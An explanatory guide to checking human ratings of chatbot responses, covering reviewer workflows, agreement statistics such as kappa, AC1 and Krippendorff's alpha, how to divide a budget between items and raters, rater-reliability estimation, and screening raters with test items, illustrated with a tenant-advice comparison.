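Independent labels are also expensive. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), hired annotators and an internal group separately judged whether AI outputs met each requirement in the benchmark. The annotation took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500. The two groups agreed on 90.44% of the requirements before adjudication, so most of the second group's labels only confirmed the first group's, but both sets were needed to identify the cases to examine.

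A client can combine voting and adjudication. For *ReportLogic* (2026), three raters independently compared pairs of research reports, choosing one of three verdicts on each quality. An expert stepped in if the raters gave three different verdicts or if their disagreement pointed to a real ambiguity, and recorded which criteria had settled the case. The tenant project allows ties, so its raters could also split three ways. A similar record of the expert's reasons would help the client improve the guidelines.

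### Whether the reviewer sees the first answer

A reviewer usually sees the rater's answer and the reason for it. This saves time, but review of this kind is probably better at catching false alarms than missed errors. If the rater writes that version A "gives a deadline without knowing the location", the reviewer can easily check the deadline. If the rater has marked no errors, the reviewer has to find the problem without help and may be inclined to trust the clean result.

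The closest evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, readers who don't know the other reader's decision recall more women for tests and detect more cancers. A third reader who settles disagreements can then reduce recalls with little loss of detection.

The second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screening mammograms, the first reader's recalls led to 616 detected cancers. The second reader, who did not see the first result, recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer.

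This is only suggestive for chatbot ratings, because cancers are rare in screening and chatbot errors are common. The medical question isn't settled either. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that there has been little research on hiding the first result, and that European guidelines no longer recommend it outside research studies.

The tenant client could have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the rater's answer and reason. This keeps the judgments independent, and the reviewer can still learn from the rater. It takes longer than ordinary review, so the client might do it for only 40 or 60 pairs. In *ParanoiaEval*, two experts similarly labelled each case without seeing each other's decisions or an AI judge's, then compared records and discussed their differences until they agreed.

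The choice of which items to review can also bias the result. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) had people label 98 items to test an automatic classifier. In the first round, only human labels that disagreed with the classifier went to adjudication, so adjudication could not have moved a label away from the classifier in any of the 13 cases. A second annotator then labelled the same items, and a third person reviewed every disagreement among the two annotators and the classifier. The classifier's score fell from 0.950 in the first round to 0.900 against the final labels.

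A client that expects B to win could make the same mistake by sending a reviewer only the votes for A. Suppose B leads by 220 to 180 and 10% of the votes for A are wrong. The reviewer described above would correctly move about 11 votes to B and wrongly move another 5. B's total would rise to about 236, even if the reviewer had no preference between the versions. The client should choose items for review at random, or review every disagreement.

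### How HelpSteer2, AEGIS and StarFlow checked their data

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia built for training reward models. About 1,000 raters in the United States, recruited through Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each response at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about one in five probably needed the extra pair.

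The project kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, and the vendor removed work by raters it didn't trust and by raters who consistently disagreed with others. These steps and clearer guidelines raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. The researchers then raised kappa to 0.791 by dropping responses whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points. Together, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

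Some of that improvement comes from the selection. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose A or B. At least three coins must land the same way, so keeping the three answers that agree most would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The effect was weaker in HelpSteer2, which used a five-point scale and had five raters for only some responses. But its kappa of 0.706 measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, so it is a poor guide to how much a new group of raters would agree.

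Dropping disagreements may be reasonable when the aim is to train a reward model, because contradictory scores can make it less accurate. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, compared with 66.1% for one built on the same base model but trained on the earlier HelpSteer data, which had only one rater per response. But the HelpSteer2 responses also came from stronger models, so better checking can't explain the whole difference.

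In the tenant project, the same rule could remove the correct rating. If three generalists give version A's deposit response a 4, and two lawyers notice the deadline and give it a 1, the client would keep the 4s. In a survey of tenants, the rule would also hide the fact that a minority feel patronised. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may disagree because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding.

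The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), divided the work among specialists from two vendors. Scale AI's raters handled general, science and coding tasks, and raters from the language company Translated handled tasks in other languages. Scale AI's raters tended to choose "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier and produced closer responses. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because each vendor had different tasks. A client that splits its lawyers between two vendors can avoid this problem by giving both groups some of the same response pairs.

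For *AEGIS*, another Nvidia project, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had 12 raters label about 26,500 prompts and conversations by the kind of unsafe content they contained. At least three raters labelled each item. Two or three times a week, the leads rechecked a random 15 of every 100 items that three raters had finished. They sent each rater corrections with short explanations that referred to the guidelines.

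Raters had at least one full working day between batches to correct their earlier work. They could search for key words from recent corrections or recheck items at random, but the leads told them to change only their own answers and not to look at anyone else's. Raters could therefore use a correction to one item to fix similar mistakes in items the leads hadn't checked, without copying each other's labels.

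A 15% audit fixes few errors directly. If a lead checked 60 of the 400 tenant pairs, the sample would contain about 6 of a single rater's 40 errors, and correcting those would leave about 34. But if 20 of the errors came from the same ambiguity, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A lead who recognised the problem could then clarify the rule and ask raters to search for the rest.

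AEGIS also held group training about every two weeks, using common disagreements as examples. This can help people apply the guidelines consistently, but if a lead teaches the wrong interpretation, everyone will make the same mistake and voting won't correct it.

A client should ask what a vendor counts as a review, because the count may include the original work. For *STARFLOW* (Bechard, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a vendor's team of 24 people in India drew diagrams of business processes, which the researchers used to train AI models. The paper reports at least three independent review stages, but this count includes the original drawing, so each diagram was checked twice after it was drawn. A quality specialist checked it for accuracy and completeness, and a further review covered its consistency with the project's requirements.

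Those checks were probably easier than reviewing a chatbot comparison, because the annotators had copied their diagrams from computer-generated originals and a reviewer could compare the two box by box. A reviewer has no such reference when deciding whether B's caution is more useful than A's direct answer.

### Who may change an answer

If a reviewer can overwrite a rater's answer, the client assumes the reviewer is right whenever the two disagree. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) has figures for testing a similar assumption about two annotators, who separately made 1,137 judgments about where AI agents had failed and disagreed on 105 of them. Human adjudicators supported the first annotator 69 times and the second 26 times, chose another label 6 times, and left 4 cases unresolved. Automatically replacing the first annotator's labels with the second's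 would have corrected 26 labels and made 69 correct ones wrong.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that can operate software on a screen, had a similar result. Adjudicators examined 110 differences between two annotators and changed 17 of the first annotator's labels. The second annotators weren't necessarily more senior than the first, as reviewers often are, so the figures don't show that reviewers are usually wrong. Adjudicators may also favour whichever label came first, which the client can prevent by hiding the order.

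In the tenant project, reviewers could correct obvious slips themselves, such as a vote for A with a comment that explains why B is better. If they disagreed with the rater's judgment, they could send the case to another lawyer with both sets of reasons. Leads would explain how to apply the guidelines, and only the client would change a rule. The client should keep the rater's original answer after every change so that it can measure how often reviewers fix or spoil answers.

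Reviewers also need a way to avoid guessing. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, let them mark a record as pass, revise, pending or invalid. One expert reviewed every record, with a procedure for escalating cases to two others. According to the documentation, this didn't give each record three independent labels. To measure agreement, the project separately had two people label 760 records independently, and a senior reviewer settled their differences.

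#### Questions and appeals

AEGIS's leads were always available to answer raters' questions, and they kept a shared list of common questions with worked examples. Other projects offer less help. An excerpt from Fowler's essay on Longreads describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A television producer told Dzieza that the reply to a detailed request for guidance was a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." On another Mercor project, with thousands of workers, the vendor deleted the help channels and provided no team leads.

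If raters can't get a clear answer to a question, some will guess and others will ask colleagues. If a reviewer answers one rater privately, that rater may follow a rule the others haven't heard. When a lawyer working as a rater asks whether to mark a missing notice period as an error, the lead should post the answer for everyone and, if it is a new rule, ask the client to add it to the guidelines.

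Published accounts of these projects rarely describe formal appeals. A simple appeals process for the tenant project would require the reviewer to name the rule behind each correction and give the rater a few days to object. A lawyer who wasn't involved would then choose between the two answers without knowing which was the rater's. If the rater was right, the original answer would go back into the data. If the guidelines supported both answers, the client would clarify the guidelines and count the case against neither person. Appeals also matter to raters because a vendor may use their error rates to decide who gets more work.

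#### When reviewers hurry or disagree

Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per item make the most money by accepting everything, since that takes one click. All 40 errors would then remain, although the client's records would show that somebody had reviewed all 400 pairs. Rewarding corrections could be worse, because a reviewer who fixes 60% of the errors but makes 10% of the correct answers wrong leaves 52 errors, more than the 40 there were before the review.

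Hourly pay removes both incentives, provided the time allowed is realistic. *ReportLogic* set its annotators' pay in advance, regardless of their answers, and a client could require the same for reviewers. The client could also have two reviewers separately check the same 40 pairs, to find out whether either accepts nearly everything or makes corrections that the other considers wrong.

If one reviewer sends back an answer that another would accept, the rater can't satisfy both, so the lead should settle the case and publish the decision. Sometimes, though, the categories themselves cause the disagreement. In *CUA-SWE*, the two annotators agreed in only 2 of 32 cases on whether an agent had misdiagnosed a software fault. Across such questions, many disagreements were over whether to choose "not observed" or "unknown". The researchers kept the original agreement figures, reported how often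 annotators had chosen "unknown", and treated these labels as exploratory.

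## Measuring agreement and deciding how many ratings to buy

When two raters judge the same items, the client can count how often they give the same answer. This count is easy to misread because it depends on how common each answer is and which ratings the client kept, as well as how well the raters understood the task. Used carefully, it helps the client decide whether to spend the rest of the budget on more items or on more raters per item.

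### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two generalists compare all 400 tenant pairs, with no ties, and pick the same winner on 304. Their raw agreement is 76%. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither had read the responses. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for two raters. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

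Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If two raters agree on 76% of pairs and each prefers B half the time, random choices at those rates would match on 50% of pairs, so kappa is $(0.76 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50)$, or 0.52. If each prefers B 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, and kappa falls to $(0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or 0.25.

| | Each version preferred half the time | B preferred 80% of the time |
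|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose B | 152 | 272 |
| Both raters choose A | 152 | 32 |
| They disagree | 96 | 96 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.25 |

In the last column, each rater picks A on 80 pairs, and the other rater agrees on only 32 of them. This disagreement matters little if the client only wants to know which version wins overall, since both raters pick B far more often. But the ratings are a poor guide if the client wants to find the questions that A answers better.

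Kappa can even be zero when raters agree almost perfectly. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should use what it knows of a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5% and kappa was 0. On another question, both annotators gave the same answer all 400 times, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The annotators hardly ever reported a fault, so we can't tell whether they would agree on one, but neither result means that they were careless.

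Raw agreement can also overstate reliability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Uneven labels are the likelier cause of this gap. The paper attributes it to balanced labels, but those would put chance agreement at 50% or less, and these figures imply about 71%.

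### A case with two very different scores

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. Kappa was 0.28, which is "fair" on a common scale of verbal labels. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on the same scale.

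AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. If $\pi$ is the average share of items that get one of two answers, AC1 sets

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

When nearly every item gets the same answer, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is small and kappa's is large. The published figures are consistent with each scientist calling about 89% of criticisms correct. At that rate, the estimate is about 80% under kappa and about 20% under AC1.

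Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because the answers are so uneven. That is defensible, but it hides low agreement about which criticisms were incorrect. If both scientists used "incorrect" equally often, each applied it to about 100 of the 908 criticisms, and they both applied it to only about 36. So when one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed roughly a third of the time.

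Comparing human and AI reviews shows what AC1 can miss. AC1 for correctness was 0.81 for criticisms by human reviewers and 0.84 for criticisms by AI, while kappa was 0.12 and 0.47. By the same estimate, the second scientist confirmed a verdict of "incorrect" about a fifth of the time for human criticisms and about half the time for AI ones. The scientists seem to have found it much easier to agree on mistakes in AI criticisms. When one answer is much more common than the others, a client should publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate either statistic and see how well raters agree on the rare answer.

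### Ordered scales and larger teams

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 then counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives bigger gaps a bigger penalty. If $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

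Linear weights set $w_{ij}$ to the gap between the scores, and quadratic weights set it to the square of the gap. Scores of 1 and 5 therefore count as four times the disagreement of scores of 4 and 5 with linear weights, and 16 times with quadratic weights, so the client should state which it used.

Weighting doesn't solve the problem with uneven answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests AI extraction of legal reasoning, two sets of scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores were the same. Linearly weighted kappa reached 0.91 on counts of citations, which varied much more.

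Most rating projects have more than two raters, and few raters see every item. Krippendorff's alpha handles both:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. The client chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by whether two categories are the same or different, or by the squared difference between two scores.

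| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, categories without an order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scores | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters who all rate every item, categories | Fleiss' kappa, an extension of the same idea |
| Any number of raters, with some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Very uneven answers | Kappa or alpha, with AC1 and the full counts |

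Kraus and Kroll give similar advice on the kappas and alpha, which they would use instead of raw percentages. The examples above are a reason to report both the coefficients and the percentages.

No single agreement threshold suits every purpose, but a client can choose one before seeing the data. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set floors of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance for agreement among its experts, as a condition for calling an AI judge adequate. The paper reports that the experts reached only 0.53 on one question and 0.49 on another. If the researchers had chosen a threshold afterwards, they could have called the same figures "moderate" and accepted them.

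### Discarding the disagreements

A client can raise reported agreement by deleting the ratings that disagree. Suppose three generalists compare the 400 tenant pairs. On 40 pairs, a confidently stated mistake misleads all three. On the other 360, each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The client uses the majority answer as the label.

| What the client does | Pairs kept | Raw agreement | Wrong labels |
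|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every vote | 400 | 71% | 77 (19%) |
| Deletes the odd vote out | 400 | 100% | 77 (19%) |
| Discards every pair with a split vote | 227 | 100% | 43 (19%) |

Deleting the dissenting vote can't change a majority, so agreement becomes perfect but every label stays the same. Discarding split pairs removes some wrong labels, but also many right ones. All 40 shared mistakes remain, and their share of the data rises from 10% to 18%.

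The second kind of filter would leave a more accurate set of labels if the raters shared fewer mistakes. If they shared none, about 98% of the unanimous labels would be right, compared with 90% of all majority labels. But the agreement figure is 100% whether the raters share many mistakes or few, so the client can't use it to tell which is true. The client also loses its hardest questions, which may be the ones where A and B differ in interesting ways.

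The practice is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes collecting three ratings per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three raters and two possible answers, any split falls below 70%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs, as in the last row of the table. HelpSteer2 used both kinds of filter and reached a kappa of 0.791.

Even unanimous labels can depend on who the raters were. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of raters on the same preference data and kept only the 2,885 items on which each pool was unanimous, about 28% of the total. The pools gave different answers on 9.2% of those items, but they ranked six models in the same order, since errors on single items can cancel out in an average. With ten models whose scores are closer together, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time.

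Readers therefore need to know whether a project calculated its agreement before or after removing disputed samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus, and reports an alpha of 0.701. That figure is much more impressive if it includes the removed samples. *OSReward* (2026) is clearer about the timing. Before any review or removals, its three annotators were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 recordings of AI agents using computers. The other 282 went to a further review, and the researchers dropped 109 recordings instead of forcing a label on them.

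A rise in agreement is more informative when it comes from clearer instructions than when it comes from deleting raters' votes afterwards, because only the instructions can change what raters do. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions for judging whether a response was correct, and unanimous agreement rose from 61% to 75%.

### More questions or more raters per question

Suppose the client can afford 1,200 ratings. It could buy three ratings for each of the 400 pairs, or collect 800 more tenants' questions and buy one rating for each. For an average score or a win rate, the answer follows from a short formula. With $N$ items and $K$ raters per item, the variance of the average is

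$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK}$$

The first variance, $\sigma_I^2$, measures real differences between items, since B answers some questions better and A answers others better. The second, $\sigma_R^2$, measures how much raters differ on the same item. More raters per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

With one rating for each of 400 pairs and a close contest, the variance of B's win rate is about 0.25/400. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of that, or about 5 percentage points. B won 220 pairs, or 55%, so the plausible range is from just above 50% to just below 60%. The client has some evidence that B is better, though not much.

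If two raters agree 76% of the time and each version wins about half the pairs, about 0.13 of the 0.25 variance comes from the items and about 0.12 from the raters. That gives the following margins.

| Design | Ratings | Margin on the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 133 questions, three raters each | 399 | 7.0 points |
| 400 questions, one rater each | 400 | 4.9 points |
| 400 questions, three raters each | 1,200 | 4.0 points |
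| 1,200 questions, one rater each | 1,200 | 2.8 points |

With 400 questions, the margin would be about 3.5 points even with unlimited raters, because another 400 tenants would have asked different questions. If the client cares only about these 400 questions, the first term, which reflects the choice of questions, disappears and extra raters are worth more.

New questions also cost money. If a new item costs $c_I$ to find and prepare and a rating costs $c_R$, the best number of raters per item is

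$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I\,\sigma_R^2}{c_R\,\sigma_I^2}}$$

If preparing a question costs four times as much as rating it, this comes to 1.9, so the client should buy two ratings per question.

The formula understates the margin of error when a few people do all the rating and each has a consistent leaning, because their differences don't cancel out over many items. Suppose the rate at which raters prefer B varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points. If four people rate 100 pairs each, the margin grows from 4.9 to about 9 points. If 40 people rate 10 pairs each, it is about 5.4. The client pays for 400 ratings either way, so it should ask the vendor to spread them over more people.

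### How many raters a single item needs

An average over 400 questions can be accurate even if most individual ratings are noisy. But a client that trains a reward model or checks an automatic grader needs a dependable score for each item, which takes several raters per item.

If $\rho_1$ is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

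$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used it to plan creativity ratings for drawings by AI agents. They began with an older collection of human drawings, in which single-rater reliability was 0.39. With eight raters per drawing, the formula gives

$$\frac{8 \times 0.39}{1 + 7 \times 0.39} \approx 0.84$$

Their minimum was 0.75. Four raters would reach 0.72 and five would reach 0.76, so five would have been enough for the human drawings.

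The researchers didn't assume that agents' drawings would be equally easy to rate, so they ran a pilot on 30 of them. It gave a single-rater reliability of 0.33, but with so few drawings the estimate was imprecise, and its lower confidence bound was 0.21. Seven raters would be enough if the reliability was 0.33, but 12 would be needed if it was as low as 0.21, so the researchers paid for 12.

The caution was justified, because in the full study the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.25 for a single rater. The average of seven raters would have had a reliability of only about 0.70, below the target. If a client had copied the 0.39 and bought five ratings, the reliability would have been even lower.

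Like high agreement, high reliability doesn't show that the scores are correct.

### Forest vs Tree and its follow-up

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of the choice between items and raters. They asked how many human ratings a benchmark needs to show reliably that one AI model is better than another. They fitted simulated raters to real datasets and gave each simulated model several answers per item. Model A answered as the human raters did, and model B did the same with added noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would distinguish the two models at the 5% significance level.

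The best design depended mostly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer, while total variation compares the full spread of answers. If 60% of people find a reply offensive and the model labels it offensive 40% of the time, total variation counts the 20-point gap as error, even if the client would accept either figure.

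| Dataset | Best design for accuracy | Best design for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES, on the safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code, on offensive language across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, with 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

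These results are for one level of added noise. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to measure the majority answer and more raters per item to measure the range of opinion. They say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the client divides them well between items and raters per item.

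The direction of this advice is sound, but its exact numbers are unsuitable for real evaluations. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations, and the best design for the job tweets leaves room for only one tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the noise makes model B worse in the same way on every item. A real chatbot may answer questions about deposits well but handle evictions badly, and six questions would probably miss that.

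*Forest vs Tree* also treated each item's ratings as if they came from new people, but in practice a strict rater is strict on every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dealt with this by resampling the real ratings in DICES, where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations. In one version they picked raters separately for each conversation, and in the other they kept the same raters throughout.

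For a score based on the spread of answers, keeping the same raters raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. The true best may be higher, since 100 was the largest number tested. When the difference between the models was smaller, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to separate them by accuracy. On the toxic comments, which groups of raters had worked through in batches of 20, taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed with accuracy as the score from 500 to 2,500, but the best number per item stayed at one.

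The two studies disagree about DICES. For accuracy at the same nominal noise level, *Forest vs Tree* recommends one rating per conversation and 1,000 ratings in total. The follow-up recommends 40 ratings per conversation and 5,000 in total, even when it ignores who the raters are. Both studies use the same raters, conversations and score, so the difference must come from how the researchers simulated the ratings and the noise. Neither study collected new ratings to test its recommendations or included the cost of finding new items.

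For the tenant project, a better guide would be a pilot in which three generalists each compare the same 50 pairs. The client can estimate both variances from their answers and use them in the formulas above. For the main comparison, the client would probably buy one rating for most pairs and a second for about 60, to keep measuring agreement.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote counts every rater equally, although some are more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates raters' accuracy and the correct answers together, without an answer key. It works in a loop:

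1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses, and estimate how often the rater gives each answer when each answer is correct.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is on every item, with more weight for accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 can separate different kinds of error. One lawyer may never miss a false statement but flag many true ones, while another does the opposite.

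This can work because accurate raters agree with other people more often. Suppose three raters choose between A and B, each version is better half the time, and their errors are independent. The first rater matches each of the others on 58% of pairs, and those two match each other on 52%. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, raters $i$ and $j$ agree at a rate $a_{ij}$ that satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

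The three agreement rates give three equations. Solving them puts the first rater's accuracy at 90% and the others' at 60%, as long as all three do better than chance. Now suppose the first rater picks A on some pair and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so A has an 80% chance of being the better response, although it lost the vote by two to one.

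The method needs a fair number of ratings from each person and, more importantly, independent errors. If four generalists regularly accept wrong deadlines that are stated confidently and one lawyer doesn't, the software will mark the lawyer as unreliable and give the lawyer's votes less weight. A few items with known answers would expose the mistake. The method also assumes that each item has a correct answer, so in a survey about whether replies feel patronising, it would treat a tenant with an unusual view as a bad rater.

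*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging raters by how consistent their own answers are, for example when the order or framing of a question changes, rather than by how often they agree with other raters. Inconsistent raters would count for less in training a reward model. This is fairer to minority opinions, because a rater can disagree with everyone and still get full weight. It won't catch somebody who is consistently wrong about housing law, so it suits questions of taste better than questions of fact.

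### Keeping disagreement as information

The same paper divides the variance in ratings into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}_{\text{artifact}} + \text{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

Some disagreement comes from raters who contradict themselves, and some from raters who hold steady but different views. A client can estimate how much comes from each by showing some raters the same reply again a week later. If one rater calls it patronising both times and another calls it fine both times, they disagree, and the client should keep both answers. If raters change their answers, the client is mostly measuring inattention or indifference.

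*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) calculated alpha separately for each question in a test of AI models. Where agreement was high, as on whether content was political (0.81), it took the majority answer as correct. Where agreement was low, it kept the full spread of human answers and measured how closely each model's probabilities matched that spread.

That is better than forcing a majority answer on every question, but a low alpha can also come from bad instructions, careless raters or very uneven answers. It is safer to decide before collecting ratings which questions are matters of opinion, and to keep the full spread of answers for those even if alpha is high.

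Measuring that spread accurately for a single reply takes many raters. If 30% of tenants would find the reply patronising, the margin of error is roughly 40 percentage points with five raters and about 9 with 100. The client could ask 100 tenants about each of ten typical replies, then collect one rating for each of the remaining replies to estimate the overall rate.

The client should store every original rating with a code for the person who gave it. According to *Whose Gold?*, HelpSteer2 was published as combined scores with no record of who gave which rating, so outsiders can't use them to recalculate agreement, look for unreliable raters or see who was in the minority.

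## Checking individual workers

A vendor that stores each rater's answers under a code can use them to decide who stays on a project and who gets more work. These decisions require evidence about individual raters, and vendors usually combine several kinds of evidence, each imperfect.

| Tool | Detects | Misses | How a rater can satisfy it without doing good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Guessing, carelessness, misread rules | Trouble with cases harder than the test | Spot the test items and take care only on those |
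| Audit of a sample | Errors in real work | Errors outside the sample, or ones the auditor shares | Learn the auditor's tastes and write plausible reasons |
| Comparison with other raters | People who answer unlike the rest | Mistakes that most raters make | Pick whatever others will probably pick |
| Time limits | Padded hours, or answers too fast for reading | How the rater used the time | Skip the fact-checking, or wait before submitting |
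| Screen monitoring | Idle time, other programs in use | Thinking, and anything on a second device | Keep typing and moving the mouse |
| Performance score | A decline across several measures | Differences in how hard people's tasks were | Raise the easiest component, often speed |

### What a ten-item test can tell

Test items look like ordinary tasks, but the organisers know the answers. A lawyer on the tenant project might get the deposit question with version A's reply, and should mark the 30-day deadline as unsupported and serious. Suppose the vendor requires nine right answers out of ten. If a rater gets each item right with probability $p$, independently, the chance of passing is

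$$p^{10} + 10p^9(1-p)$$

A rater whose accuracy matches the 90% pass mark still fails about 26% of the time. A rater who is right only 70% of the time passes about 15% of the time.

A longer test reduces the role of luck, but the vendor also has to set the pass mark between the accuracy it wants and the accuracy it won't accept.

| Test | Rater who is right 90% of the time fails | Rater who is right 70% of the time passes |
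|---|---|---|
| 9 right out of 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 45 right out of 50 | 38% | Less than 0.1% |
| 41 right out of 50 | 2% | 4% |

A longer test with the same 90% pass mark removes even more of the good raters, because their expected score is exactly the pass mark and slight bad luck puts them below it.

Mistakes in the answer key also make accurate raters much more likely to fail. If the key is wrong on one of the ten items and each item has two possible answers, the chance that a 90% accurate rater fails rises from 26% to 57%. Several people should therefore answer the test items before the vendor uses them to judge anyone.

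Suppose a vendor has 100 raters, of whom 80 are right 90% of the time and 20 are right 70% of the time. The ten-item test removes about 21 of the good raters and 17 of the poor ones, so more than half the raters it removes are good. Average accuracy rises from 86% to 89%. The 50-item test with a pass mark of 41 removes about 2 good raters and 19 poor ones, and raises average accuracy to almost 90%.

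Zhang and colleagues spent $43 per worker on screening. At that rate, replacing 21 good raters would cost about $900, not counting training on the guidelines. Replacing specialists would cost far more. Each person removed also loses an income, about $435 a week at the median pay and hours in the Communications Workers of America's survey. The losses grow if the vendor repeats the test, because only 40% of the good raters would pass it three months running.

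Fifty test items are a lot for a small project. The client might prefer to have 40 generalists rate ten tenant pairs each, to reduce the influence of any one person's leanings, but the test would then be five times as long as the work. The vendor could test people when it recruits them, or combine each person's test results over several projects.

### Choosing test items and paying for good answers

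Preference data rarely has a clear answer key, because careful people can prefer different responses. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend testing raters with items that look like the rest of the work but have near-certain answers. They suggest a few tens to a hundred such items, because raters can more easily game a small set.

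To find items for checking workers with little manual work, researchers have used a reward model to select the pairs on which it is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model matched the human labels more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of pairs. Experts can then check the selected pairs.

They tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. The reward model selected some of the test items, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared people who had answered every test item correctly with people who had missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger for the items the reward model had selected, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. That comparison can't show whether a bonus would make anyone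 more careful.

Selecting test items by certainty also tends to favour easy ones. These should expose a worker who isn't reading, but they may not expose a generalist who reads carefully and still believes a wrong deadline when it is stated confidently. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the answer key could even list version A's answer as correct. The tenant project's lawyers should write some of the test items, using mistakes that have fooled people before.

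Liu and colleagues also modelled how raters might respond to a bonus for passing. The company can't see effort directly, and the rater weighs the bonus against the effort of working carefully. With a fixed percentage pass mark, a longer test makes it safer to do slightly less work. For example, if the pass mark is 41 out of 50, a rater who slips from 90% to 85% accuracy still passes about 79% of the time. With the same percentage pass mark on a 200-item test, the chance is about 90%. The vendor has to adjust the pass mark and the bonus as the test grows, or raters who respond to the incentive will let their accuracy fall towards the pass mark.

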